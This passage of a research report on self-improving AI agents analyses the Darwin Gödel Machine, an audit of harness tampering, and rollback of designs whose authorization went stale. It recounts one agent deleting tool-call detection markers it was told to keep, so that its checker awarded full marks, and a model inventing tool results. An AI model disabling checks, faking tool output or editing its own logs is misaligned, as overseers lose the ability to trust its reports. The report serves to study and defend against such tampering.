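This helped most outside programming. The original DGM prompt was written to improve coding ability, and the median test score was 0.0 on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers. The score rose to 0.59 after the researchers rewrote the prompt for that task. The hyperagent reached 0.71 without researchers tailoring its prompt to the task, although its lead over the DGM with the rewritten prompt was not statistically significant.

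A hyperagent can also edit its own memory and logging, but it cannot change the evaluator, the test data, the language model or the number of rounds. In a side experiment, the researchers also let it rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run it produced variants of a well-known formula that gives a bonus to rarely tried options. The average score on two kinds of task was 0.491 with the rewritten rules, compared with 0.428 with random choice and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

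Other successors change different parts:

- *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each edit on comparisons between agents across the archive, where the DGM used one agent's attempt at one task.
- *HELIX* (2026) changes the model along with the harness.
- *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve as well, but checks each new evaluator against independent correct answers before accepting it.

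An auditor comparing two versions of the DGM could treat the model and the evaluator as constants. For HELIX or the Red Queen system, the auditor would also need a record of changes to those parts.

### The safeguards

Zhang and colleagues describe five main safeguards in the DGM experiments:

- Agents ran and edited themselves in isolated sandboxes, with limited network access and no means of changing the host computer.
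- Every run had a strict time limit.
- Agents could modify only their own Python code, and only to improve results on specific benchmarks.
- The programs that chose parents and maintained the archive were out of the agents' reach.
- The archive recorded the lineage of code changes and evaluations, so people could review a version's history or return to an earlier one.

The researchers also monitored scores and code changes, and did not use the resulting agents for real development work. But no one approved new versions before they were tested or became parents. The abstract lists "human oversight" among the precautions, which here means watching the process and reviewing its records.

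The limit on editing was also looser than it sounds, since an agent written in Python can become almost any program. The paper's ethics statement describes the permitted scope as the agent's code "and evaluation harnesses", which would be a serious weakness if it meant agents could edit the code that scored them. The selection process was kept fixed mainly to save computation, whereas *Hyperagents* cites safety and preventing evaluation gaming as reasons for keeping parts of its system fixed.

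Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents, but they did find objective hacking in a separate experiment that used a different score.

### Tool calls that never happened

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context contained a very long record of earlier work, it sometimes wrote a command and a made-up result as plain text without running anything. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, when no tests had run. According to Sakana AI's own account of the project, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the invented log became part of the agent's context, so the agent later assumed that its changes had passed the tests.

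The researchers ran the DGM for 150 rounds to see if it could fix this problem. To detect invented tool calls, they had the agent's code write markers into the log whenever a tool actually ran. A separate checker then searched the model's own text for these markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool call.

Each agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for avoiding invented tool calls. If it avoided them completely, it could earn up to one more point on that task for using tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average across the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

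Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result. Its ancestors first improved the recording of tool use, which made invented calls easier to detect. They then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the text when the tool had not run. Zhang and colleagues consider this a real but partial solution.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, the second of which removed the markers. The researchers had explicitly told the agents not to change them. The new code recorded the same information under ordinary field names and included a comment about using a "structured format instead of text markers". Without the markers, the checker found nothing and gave full marks, although the model could still invent tool calls.

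The two scores differ only slightly, by the equivalent of one point on one of the three tasks. A checker that reads only the output also can't tell the two remedies apart, because both remove what it checks for, so a reviewer needs to see the code. Agent 96's method first determines whether the tool ran, so it can stop a false result from misleading the agent later, while Agent 114's change only disables the detection.

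### How objective hacking gets selected

Objective hacking requires only a flawed score and a search that favours high scores, so it can happen without the model intending to cheat. The edit that produced agent 114 looks like routine tidying, and the published record doesn't show why the model made it.

Suppose that one edit in 50 happens to disable the markers. If the edits are independent, the chance that at least one of 150 does so is:

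1 − (49/50)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

An accidental edit of this kind would still put an agent at the top of the ranking, so removing models that deliberately cheat would not remove the problem. A better evaluator would help more. This one treated a missing marker as a sign of success. It could instead have made the agent run a known command first and rejected any agent whose log lacked the expected marker.

The researchers had hidden the checker's code from the agents during self-modification. They report, without giving rates, that objective hacking was more frequent when the code was visible. The likely reason is that the code shows exactly which output earns a high score, so a model can write an edit to produce it. With the code hidden, the model has to find such an edit by chance or from other clues.

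The markers were in the code the agent was editing, their names described their purpose, and the instruction to leave them alone was also a clue that they mattered. Hiding the checker protected the scoring rule but not the data the rule depended on. Secrecy also becomes less useful over a long search, because the agent can learn something about what the checker rewards from each score.

### Two records, one of them editable

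The hacked agent had the highest score, so the score alone did not reveal the problem. Sakana AI credits the traceable lineage with exposing it. Anyone comparing agent 114 with its parent could see that the lines that wrote the markers had been removed, but a person still had to look at the change after the test. If the DGM had automatically deployed its highest-scoring agent, the company would have been using an agent with a disabled detector.

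Only one of the experiment's two records was reliable. The agent could edit the code that logged its tool calls, so that log stopped being evidence as soon as the agent changed the code. The outer program, which the agent could not modify, kept the archive of code changes. Storing the tool-call log more securely would not have helped, because the markers were never written to it.

A more reliable design would record tool calls where they happen, for example by having the sandbox log every command it executes. The checker could then compare the model's claims with a record that the agent had no part in writing. Gertler and colleagues apply the same principle when they propose checking independently what is running. This design would also protect against changes like agent 114's that happen by accident.

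A lineage helps only if someone examines it, and a search can produce far more changes than people have time to read. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) later examined real runs of several systems and found edits that inflated scores or broke integrity rules. These edits were often in the ancestors of the best agent.

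## An audit of the change records of five agent-design systems

The edit that disabled the DGM's tool-call check was discovered only because someone compared the new agent's code with its parent's. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang and colleagues used a language model to make similar comparisons across the published runs of five systems. Four of them design agents: AFlow, the DGM, Hyperagents, and Meta Agent Search (listed in the audit as ADAS). The fifth is an automated research system that Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) present in *ScientistOne*. Wang and colleagues treat it as a boundary case because it edits its task's files but doesn't redesign its own harness.

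*Harness tampering* is the audit's term for a harness change that makes results look better without making the agent more capable, or that breaks a rule, such as one on access or record-keeping. It includes objective hacking through the harness as well as changes that don't raise any score.

### Five places and seven obligations

The unit of the audit is one round of redesign, with every edit the system applied in that round. Wang and colleagues sort each problem first by where in the design loop it occurs:

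- execution, where the system loads, configures and runs a design;
- evaluation, where it turns outputs into scores or judgments;
- selection, where it accepts, rejects or promotes designs;
- recording, where it writes down versions, results and decisions;
- propagation, where it passes designs, records or memory on to later rounds.

They then ask which of seven obligations the change breaks. The illustrations below use the question-answering pipeline from earlier.

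| Obligation | Condition that must hold | Illustration of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A score supports the conclusion people draw from it | The accuracy figure leaves out questions the pipeline declined |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the result or event it describes | The pipeline got 140 of 200 right, but the file lists 200 |
| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows its required procedure | The candidate gets more attempts per question than the rules allow |
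| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions stay within permitted limits | The pipeline reads held-out answers |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files keep their contents | A change alters the test questions |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item carries the right version, run and source | Version 1's score appears under version 2 |
| Required-set completeness | Every required item is present | Twenty failed questions are missing from the results |

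In the paper's main example, most of a large change is harmless, but two lines overwrite the computed accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it. A selection rule that reads the saved file will then favour this design over better ones. The evaluation worked, so the problem belongs under recording and representational fidelity.

Both labels depend only on comparing the code before and after the change, not on what the model intended or whether the change helped the new design. An ordinary bug can therefore count as tampering.

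### A test set with planted edits

Real design changes have no verified labels to check an auditor's answers against, so Wang and colleagues planted edits in recorded changes from Hyperagents, the DGM and AFlow. For each change, they recovered the full set of edits and the earlier version of every affected file. They then had GPT 5.6 Sol insert between one and five pairs of edits, guided by real examples that people had found. Each pair had one edit that broke a chosen obligation and one harmless edit, in the same place and with the same apparent purpose. GPT wrote both edits, so an auditor could not pass by recognizing its coding style.

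The test had two parts. In classification (1,765 samples), the auditor saw the whole change and judged specified lines. In localization (1,801 samples), it had to find the tampering on its own.

| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Right place in the loop | Right obligation | Planted tampering found | Harmless planted edits flagged | Cost of localization test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 47.6% | 49.5% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
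| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 45.1% | 52.3% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 46.8% | 52.3% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 51.5% | 50.7% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |
| Random guessing | 49.6% | 10.7% | 8.0% | 7.6% | 8.5% | none |

The best auditors could usually tell tampering from a similar harmless edit, but they named the right category only about half the time. Missed edits counted as wrong in both category columns, but Opus missed too few for this to explain its low category scores. A company could use such a model to decide which changes a person should read, but should not rely on it to explain what went wrong.

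The trained Qwen model's results show how headline measures can mislead. Wang and colleagues report that training raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 43.8% to 69.6%, with an accuracy of 53.5%. But if 53.5% of the samples were cases of tampering, an auditor that flagged every sample would get the same F1 and accuracy. The model also flagged 81% of the harmless planted edits in the localization test, so it had probably learned to flag nearly everything.

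The planted edits are also limited to the kinds of tampering that one model, GPT 5.6 Sol, generated. For the real audit, Wang and colleagues chose Luna, a cheaper model from the same family. Luna may do worse on problems that neither model would generate.

### What the flagged rates support

Luna then examined the main runs of each system, one round at a time.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Total findings | Average findings in the final best agent's ancestry |
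|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS (Meta Agent Search) | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 | Records insufficient |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 | 0.3 |

These figures count rounds, whereas Luna's 6.3% false-alarm rate applies to single edits, and one round can contain many. If Luna wrongly flags each harmless edit independently with probability 0.063, the chance of at least one false alarm among k harmless edits is:

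1 − 0.937ᵏ

That is 18% for three edits and 48% for ten. Three harmless edits per round would be enough to account for all of AFlow's rate. Luna may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary edits, since the harmless edits in the test were made to look like tampering. It also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, which would make the true rates higher. But the test did not score flags on the original code around the planted edits, and the real audit covers only such code.

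Wang and colleagues checked part of the test set by hand and inspected a sample of Luna's predictions, and they put the results in a supplement. The rates in the table are based on Luna's flags and are not corrected for errors. They are a good reason to have people read these changes, but they do not establish that 84.6% of Meta Agent Search's rounds contained a real violation.

A finding can also be a minor, accidental error. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues reprint notes that the system kept about its progress in predicting which papers a conference would accept. One note gives version 64 an accept rate of 53%, and another gives the same version a reject rate of 53%. At least one must be wrong. The error looks like a slip, but it would still violate representational fidelity. The audit does not rank its findings by severity, so a slip like this could count as much as a false test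 score.

Luna assigned 59% of the Hyperagents findings to the evaluation category, although the program could not edit the official evaluator. Many of these findings may concern measurements the program added for its own use, such as the performance tracker it wrote to compare versions. Luna may also have mistaken ordinary task code for evaluation code, because some of the program's tasks, such as reviewing papers, consist of making judgments. The figure is not evidence that Hyperagents rewrote its official test scores.

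AFlow has the most restricted search space of the four agent-design systems and the lowest rate, while Meta Agent Search writes whole agents and has the highest. This fits the idea that restricting the search space prevents tampering, but AFlow also makes only one modification per round, so Luna had less new code to flag each time. The systems also had different models, tasks and run lengths. A better test would run one system with a narrow and a wide search space, keep everything else the same, and have people confirm the findings.

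ScientistOne's 29.6% contrasts with its developers' own audit. Meng and colleagues reran its submitted code with the original evaluator and reproduced the reported score in all 12 papers they checked this way. They also found no invented references among 337. Both audits can be right because Meng and colleagues checked finished papers, while Luna checked the changes along the way. Before writing a paper, ScientistOne also filters out solutions it has flagged for breaking the task's rules. For the four other research systems Meng and colleagues tested, the share of papers whose scores they could reproduce was as low as 42%. Rerunning the code is a useful check because it does not rely on the system's own records.

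### Early changes in the best agents' ancestry

Wang and colleagues traced the best agent in each run back through its ancestors and counted the findings in that lineage. In Hyperagents and the DGM, some findings from the first ten rounds were still in the lineage when the runs ended, after 80 to 100 rounds. Some of AFlow's final agents had no findings in their lineage.

Long lineages would accumulate findings even if selection ignored tampering. At 1.18 findings per round, three typical DGM rounds would produce the 3.5 findings in its best agents' ancestry. To learn whether selection favours flagged changes, an auditor would have to compare how often they appear among all candidates with how often they appear among those that became ancestors. Gong and colleagues' measure makes a similar comparison for risk, but the audit does not report one for flagged changes. The audit describes the inherited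 findings as active, but the main paper doesn't explain how the researchers confirmed that the flagged code still affected the final agent.

Persistence still matters for rollback, because a developer who discovers in round 80 that an earlier change was bad may have to go back to round 5 and then decide which later improvements to rebuild.

### What a design log must hold

The audit was possible because the developers had published detailed records. It could not trace lineages in Meta Agent Search because that system's records lacked the necessary links. The audit's method and failures suggest the minimum that any design log should contain.

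| Entry | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every edit in full, with the earlier files | Find two altered lines in a large change |
| The parents of each version | Trace which later designs inherited a problem |
| Failed and rejected candidates | Check whether selection favours risky designs |
| The output and score for each test question | Recalculate the total and compare it with the recorded one |
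| The exact version of the evaluator and tests | Tell whether two scores are comparable |
| The selection rule, the candidates compared and any random draw | Check that the rule produced the recorded choice |

Developers are most likely to leave out the failures. The DGM's archive, for example, omits agents that stopped working, so an auditor with only the archive would not know what those agents had tried to change.

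*HarnessOpt-Bench*, by Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), includes a more extreme case. The researchers asked language models to improve an agent's harness and kept every version. One model made seven edits affecting three quarters of the harness parts the researchers tracked, then submitted the original harness. A record of only the final designs would not show any of these edits.

It is also useful to know why a change was rejected. In an experiment in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), an AI system proposed raising the limit on a coding agent's working steps from 12 to 18. With the higher limit, the agent did better on the tasks used to develop the change but did worse on separate validation tasks and exceeded its computing budget, so the promotion gate rejected the change. An auditor who saw only the score on the development tasks would think the gate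 had made a mistake.

Some proposed logs already record refusals. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a controlling agent that decides on proposals from other agents, writes exactly one log entry per decision, and records which rule each refused proposal would have broken. *ESAA* (2026), a logging system for software agents, also has an entry type for rejected output. In one of its case studies, however, the log used 5 of the 15 available entry types and left out file changes on the grounds that a reader could infer them from tasks marked complete. This saves space but is a poor choice for detecting tampering, because an auditor needs to check the file changes against the report of completion.

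The evaluator's version matters because old scores can become misleading. Shah and Kathrotia point out that if developers tighten their safety rules during a search, an older design may keep a high score it would no longer earn. The system can then continue to base new designs on an unsafe one until someone retests it.

### Keeping the log out of reach

A record that the agent can edit is weak evidence even when the agent is honest, as the DGM's tool-call log showed. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of commercial coding tools that found agents could alter or delete their own local logs.

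Like Gertler and colleagues, they recommend keeping logs where the agent cannot write to them, and they recommend the same for tests and scoring code. A redesigned agent should also never be able to give itself more access than its parent had. Otherwise, one approved edit could remove the log's protection, and every later entry would be unreliable.

Ursekar and colleagues show that this arrangement is practical. In their benchmark, the model doing the redesign can read the development tasks and its evaluation results but can write only to the harness. A separate server holds the final test questions and runs the test only after the model has chosen its design. In most of the 111 scored runs, the chosen design's final test score was lower than the best validation score the model had seen during its search. Repeated selection on the same questions favours lucky results, so this drop can occur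 without tampering. Ursekar and colleagues call their benchmark "hack-resistant, not hackproof", because a model can still learn the quirks of an evaluator it cannot edit.

### Event logs that rebuild the system's state

Most agent programs store their current state separately from their log, so the two may not match. In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) proposes deriving the state from the log instead. The program, ActiveGraph, records every event in an append-only log, where old entries can't be changed, and computes its current state by replaying the events in order. Software engineers call this event sourcing.

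Each event has an identifier, a type, its contents, a time, the person or component that produced it and, if there is one, the earlier event that caused it. In the question-answering example, the meta-agent's proposal, the test results and the promotion of version 2 would be separate events, and an auditor could trace the causes from the promotion back to the proposal. Changes to an agent's rules are also events, so a redesign would appear in the same record as the work it affected.

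Language models can give different answers to the same request, which would normally make a run impossible to repeat. ActiveGraph stores each answer and reuses it during a replay. In strict mode, it runs the agent's code again, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops at the first difference. A developer can also branch a run to test a change. If the change comes at step 150 of 200, the branch reuses the stored answers for the first 149 steps and calls the model only for the rest.

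Nakajima suggests that a self-improving agent could test each redesign on such a branch before adopting it, but did not build or evaluate an agent that does this. The demonstration run used prerecorded model and tool responses to produce an investment report on three companies, and it generated 671 events. This is evidence that a run can be reconstructed from the log, but not that the design would catch tampering.

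A log that replays perfectly can still be false. If a redesigned component saves an accuracy of 1.0 whatever the result, it will save 1.0 again in every replay. To catch this, an auditor would need the answers to the individual questions, recorded by something the component cannot change. ActiveGraph also relies on developers to send all outside actions through its own tools. Code that bypasses these tools runs normally the first time, and ActiveGraph detects the problem only if a later replay turns out differently. Nakajima lists several ways the design can fail, but does not discuss an agent that can write directly to the log's storage.

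*L3M*, by Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), describes a system from Amazon with firmer limits on who writes the log. Only the harness can add entries, and agents can reach the log only through the tools it provides. Agents can write new tools for themselves, but a new tool gets no permission that the agent writing it lacked. The system stores the record authorizing an action before the action starts, so after a crash the log still shows whether the system authorized the action, though it may not show whether the action finished. Returning to an earlier point adds an entry and leaves the later history in place. The paper describes how one agent could use these logs to improve others, but it reports no measured gains.

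## Approved designs that became unsafe: an experiment on authorization and rollback

Shah and Kathrotia warned that even a complete log that is out of the agent's reach can contain approvals that no longer hold. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a self-improving system stops running a design with an outdated approval once new tests reveal the problem. Under two common selection rules, the system often kept running the design, even when a correct one was already in storage.

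### A stored permission check

Suppose an agent must check with a permission service before every protected action, such as opening a customer's file. In the study's accounting, a full check takes 12 units and the action takes 1. The meta-agent, which the study calls the editor, looks for ways to reduce the total. It finds that each access token has a version number that changes whenever someone alters the token's permissions, and that reading this number takes only 1 unit. The editor therefore revises the agent to store the result of its first check and reuse it until the number changes. For ten requests in a row, the original agent uses 130 units. The revised agent uses 14 for the first request and 2 for each of the others, a total of 32. It passes every test and is correct under the current rules.

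Then the service introduces delegation, which lets a manager pass permission on to an assistant. If the manager loses access, the assistant should lose it too, but the version number on the assistant's token stays the same. The revised agent therefore detects no change and keeps opening files after the assistant's permission has ended. The original agent still behaves correctly because it checks with the service every time.

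Security engineers have known about this hazard for decades. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) advised skepticism towards proposals to save time by remembering the result of an authority check, because the system must update those results whenever authority changes. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a more general problem, in which legitimate stored information becomes unsafe when an agent reuses it outside the conditions in which it was valid. A stored test result that approves a design can go out of date in the same way.

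### Editing one program and running another

Besides the incumbent, the program already in use, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three roles that a program can have:

- The *founder* is the initial program, which is correct at the start.
- The *editing parent* is the program that the editor receives and revises.
- The *deployed program* is the one that handles requests after the round's decision.

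One program can have several of these roles at once. Only the deployed program acts, so an unsafe editing parent does no direct harm while the editor works on it, unless it is also deployed.

In each round, the editor writes two new versions of the parent. The system tests both versions and the incumbent, then deploys one that passes, normally the cheapest. The environment keeps its own record of protected actions, so programs cannot hide them. A program counts as safe if it takes no unauthorized action. To count as fully correct, it must also complete all the permitted work, which rules out programs that refuse every request.

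### When every candidate fails

Let A_g be the set of programs that pass the tests in round g, and w_g the program deployed afterwards. The keep rule is:

w_g = the preferred program in A_g, if any program passes

w_g = w_(g−1), the incumbent, if none passes

The rule is a sensible way to protect a working program from bad replacements, but it assumes that the incumbent works. Suppose the delegation change has just taken effect and the system tests three programs:

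| Program | Behaviour after the manager loses access | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | Reuses the old permission for every request | Fails: unauthorized actions |
| New version A | Asks the service on every tenth request | Fails: unauthorized actions in between |
| New version B | Refuses all requests, including permitted ones | Fails: permitted work not done |

None passes, so the incumbent keeps running, even though the system has just detected that the incumbent opens files without permission. Version B would have been safer. An engineer who reads "both candidates rejected" in the log could easily conclude that the promotion gate worked.

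Zhang and colleagues observed this repeatedly in 198 runs in which the permission rules never changed. From round 4, when full testing began, the system selected an unsafe program 346 times. Each time, all three programs had failed and the incumbent's code stayed in place. One editor, Qwen3 Coder, accounted for 345 of these cases, which made up 58% of its selections from round 4 on. Because the cases came from only nine starting programs, they are better evidence of how long a failure can last than of how often one begins.

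In a separate run, the system accepted a faulty program for handling user consent in round 3 and was still running it in round 12, although every candidate had failed the full tests since round 4. The program's cost had fallen from 1,584 units to 396. It took 15 unauthorized actions on 24 hidden tests.

This happens less often with stronger editors, but when it does, the rule has the same effect. The researchers gave 42 failed programs to GPT-5.6 Sol and to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both new versions failed along with the incumbent in six of GPT's cases and eight of Sonnet's. The keep rule left an unsafe program running in all 14 cases, while restoring the founder made all 14 safe. Both rules used the same programs and test results, so the choice of rule explains the whole difference.

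### After the permission rules changed

The experiment on changing rules used 72 runs, 24 each with GPT, Sonnet and Qwen. For four rounds, the editors cut costs while the system applied every test then available. The researchers then introduced a new dependency with its documentation and tests. In half the runs, this dependency was delegation. In the rest, it was a file's classification, which someone could raise above a token's clearance level, again without changing the token.

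At that point, 22 of GPT's 24 programs were unsafe. None of the other editors' programs were unsafe, though Sonnet's often failed to complete permitted work. All 72 founders remained fully correct.

GPT had looked like the safest editor while the rules stayed the same. It never produced an unsafe deployed program in its 66 of the 198 runs described earlier, and its savings were among the largest. Its programs may depend more heavily on the assumptions behind the current tests, possibly because a better optimizer removes more of the checks that look redundant under those tests. The study does not test this explanation, and the pattern is not universal. On a task built around Casbin, a real permissions engine, some of the failures that persisted under old scores were Sonnet's.

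The unsafe programs were easy to replace. When the system retested the incumbent and edited it as usual, no unsafe program remained in use after the next round. The failures lasted only when the system chose from an archive of earlier designs by their old test results. Zhang and colleagues separated two places where such a system could use current tests instead:

| Tests used to choose the editing parent | Tests used to choose the deployed program | Unsafe at the end, original tests | Unsafe at the end, independent tests |
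|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 22 of 72 | 23 of 72 |
| Current | Old | 22 of 72 | 23 of 72 |
| Old | Current | 0 of 72 | 2 of 72 |
| Current | Current | 0 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Rechecking only the editing parent did not make the deployed program safer. The editor started from sound code, but the system still ran whichever program had the best old result. In 123 of the 132 unsafe selections based on old results, a new version that passed the current tests was already available. Rechecking only the deployed program removed every failure on the original tests, even though the editor sometimes worked from unsafe code.

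### Old scores in an archive

A separate study of 48 runs used parts of existing search software. Half the runs used OpenEvolve, and half used the DGM's own functions for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring. GPT and Sonnet made the edits, and the new dependency appeared after eight edits. When the system chose a program by its stored score, it chose an unsafe one in 22 runs, all with GPT as the editor. (The previous experiment also had 22 unsafe programs, by coincidence.) The same 22 programs were still selected after 100 edits, although each of those archives also contained a correct program.

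In one delegation run, the program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.108 but scored zero on the new tests. Although the archive held correct programs from edits 9 and 13, selection by stored score still returned the third edit's program after 100 edits. When the researchers retested the archive, the system switched to the program from edit 13 before the editor wrote any new code.

This retesting, which the study calls a score refresh, updates the stored scores and the feedback that the editor receives. The researchers refreshed the scores after 20 edits and compared the results after 60:

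| Result after 60 edits | Old scores | Refreshed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, original tests | 22 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Fully correct, original tests | 7 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Unsafe, independent tests | 25 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Fully correct, independent tests | 6 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

The independent tests, which neither the editor nor the selection rule could access, had longer chains of delegation and mixed different requests together. One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored a separate answer for each request but only one shared version number. After a permission changed, checking request A updated the shared number. When request B arrived, the number looked current, so the program reused B's old answer. A refreshed score still covers only the situations in the tests.

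The DGM functions used in the study do not refresh scores when the evaluator changes. Zhang and colleagues found the same omission in the selection code of SICA, another self-improving coding agent. The omission does little harm in research on a fixed benchmark, but it becomes a fault when a company uses the same design for a live service whose rules change.

### Founder, rollback or pause

The study compares three alternatives to keeping a failed incumbent: restoring the founder, running a stored design that passes the current tests (*validated rollback*), and pausing until a design passes. In one comparison, three weaker editors spent six rounds trying to repair 42 failed programs. Under the rule of keeping the incumbent, 140 of the 252 selected programs were fully correct, and 14 runs ended with an unsafe program. With either founder restoration or validated rollback, all 252 were correct.

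Restoring the founder is the simplest rule, and a developer can prepare for it before the search begins. But it loses every saving the search has made, at least until a new version passes. It also works only if the founder is still correct. In 24 other runs, the researchers introduced a receipt requirement that made every stored program invalid, including the founder, so the only safe option was to pause. Twenty-three of the runs had a correct program after one round of repairs. The other needed two rounds, and in that run the keep rule used an unsafe program for a round, while the pausing rule ran nothing. A pause also stops permitted work, so it suits a payment system better than a hospital alarm.

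Validated rollback can preserve more of the savings, but it depends on retesting. Zhang and colleagues checked what would have happened if the system had reverted to the latest program that passed the complete old tests. In the 72 runs with a changed permission rule, 20 of these previously approved programs were unsafe and another 15 made other errors. An operations team that restores the "last approved version" in an emergency could therefore reinstall an unsafe or faulty program. Even with retesting, the team would need to know whether the stored copy still reproduces the old behaviour.

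A rollback can also cause new harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns that a restored agent may send a payment twice or grant a permission that someone has since revoked. The agent generates its requests again after the restart, and outside services treat them as new. Only 27 of the 435 surveyed works offered any rollback mechanism.

Lonkar (2026) notes in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that a rollback cannot undo actions taken outside the system. A correct final program is therefore weak evidence of a safe run. Of the 198 runs under unchanged rules, 66 used Sonnet. All 66 ended with a correct program, but 39 had used an unsafe one earlier. Almost all of these unsafe selections came in the first three rounds, when the system applied only half of its tests.

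### Which program to repair

Which version the editors revised did affect how quickly they repaired a failure. When the three weaker editors kept revising the current code, 14 of the 42 failed programs were still unsafe after six rounds. When they revised the founder instead, one was still unsafe. The founder still contained the permission check that the failed program had lost, which probably made the repair easier. GPT and Sonnet repaired almost every program from either starting point, so the choice matters most for weaker editors.

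One recorded repair added a single condition requiring the stored consent to date from the current version of the permissions. The failed program had carried out four requests, two of them after the user withdrew consent. The repaired program carried out the first two and refused the two that followed the withdrawal. It used 50 units on this test, up from 16, largely because the failed program had skipped necessary checks.

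### What remained of the savings

The largest experiment followed 288 starting programs through 12 rounds under unchanged rules. It covered session permissions, file access, tool approval and user consent. Each final program's savings are relative to the running cost of the starting program it descended from.

| Policy | Fully correct at the end | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the current program, full tests from round 4 | 193 of 288 | 60.9% |
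| Revise the founder, full tests from round 4 | 269 of 288 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorized actions as they happen | 253 of 288 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 288 of 288 | 43.5% |
| Full tests from the start | 288 of 288 | 43.4% |

The two policies whose final programs were all correct kept savings of over 43%. The 60.9% in the first row is not a fair target, because some of those programs achieved their savings only by skipping required checks. Blocking unauthorized actions made every program safe but did not repair the code, and 35 programs still made other errors. Savings from validated rollback ranged from 22% for tool approval to 78% for session permissions.

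These figures leave out the cost of testing. With validated rollback, the total cost including tests was 64.8% of the founder's when each selected program handled 100 batches of routine work, and 61.8% when it handled 10,000. The cost of testing per batch falls in proportion to the number of batches B, so these two figures imply:

total cost relative to the founder ≈ 0.618 + 3.0/B

The two costs are equal at about eight batches, so a company that replaces its program more often would spend more on tests than it saved. The calculation excludes the price of the language model that writes the edits. In the runs with a changed permission rule, checking deployed programs against current tests kept an average saving of 36.4% and required 23% more tests than relying on old results.

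### Reliable tests and announced changes

The experiments use small authorization programs, editors that never change, and founders that are correct at the start. The researchers also designed the rule changes and supplied new tests as soon as each change took effect. In a company, another team might update the permission service without telling the people running the agent, and nothing would prompt a retest. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording which rules each evaluation used, so that a system can recheck its designs when a relevant dependency changes. People who sign off on designs need the same information. An engineer who approved the stored permission check before delegation existed would have made a reasonable decision, but would later need to know that the rules behind it had changed.

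The results also depend on tests that judge programs correctly. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learn trading skills, where success is harder to measure. Acceptance tests for updates agreed with later held-out results only about 56% of the time. Stricter acceptance rules cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. When the researchers reversed a market pattern that the agents had learned, no method reliably revised the outdated rule. Rechecking old designs would give less protection in a setting like this than it did in the permission tasks.

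Zhang and colleagues also tried more natural tasks, in which agents handled airline and retail customers. In each test, the customer had withdrawn permission four exchanges earlier. The agents proposed an unauthorized change in 42 of 224 tests before any self-improvement and in 40 of 224 after six rounds. Repeated self-improvement did not make them measurably more likely to act on outdated permission.

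## Conservative Meta-Agent Search: a closed set of edits and a statistical test

The editors in the authorization experiment wrote new program code in every round and relied on tests to catch mistakes. *Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (Alzahrani, 2026) describes CMAS, a system in which a language model can choose only from a fixed list of edits. An edited design replaces the current one only if it beats it in a statistical test.

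CMAS manages a team of language-model agents that make weekly investment decisions in a simulated market. Up to six specialists each study one aspect of the market, such as price trends or the risk of extreme losses, and another step combines their views. A team that suits a growing economy may do badly in a crisis, so once a month a language model called the proposer suggests eight new designs for the team.

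### What the proposer can change

A *typed edit* is a change from a fixed list of permitted kinds, recorded in a form that a program can check. The proposer makes each candidate by applying one typed edit to a design from the archive. In the published example, the edit adds the specialist in extreme losses and removes the one in market sentiment. The archived design need not be the running team's, so a candidate can differ from the running team by more than one edit.

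| Part of the design | Permitted options |
|---|---|
| Specialists | Any subset of the six roles |
| Communication links | Up to ten, with no loops |
| Combining the answers | Five methods, such as debate or weighting by confidence |
| Language models | Three |
| Budget | One, two or four times the basic allowance |
| Checking | No check, or one of four kinds, such as recomputing the numbers |
| Prompts | One named field per candidate |

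Even without counting the links, models and prompts, these options allow 63 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 4,725 designs, and a reviewer could read any of them as a short list of settings. The prompts are the least restricted part, because the published list does not specify their wording.

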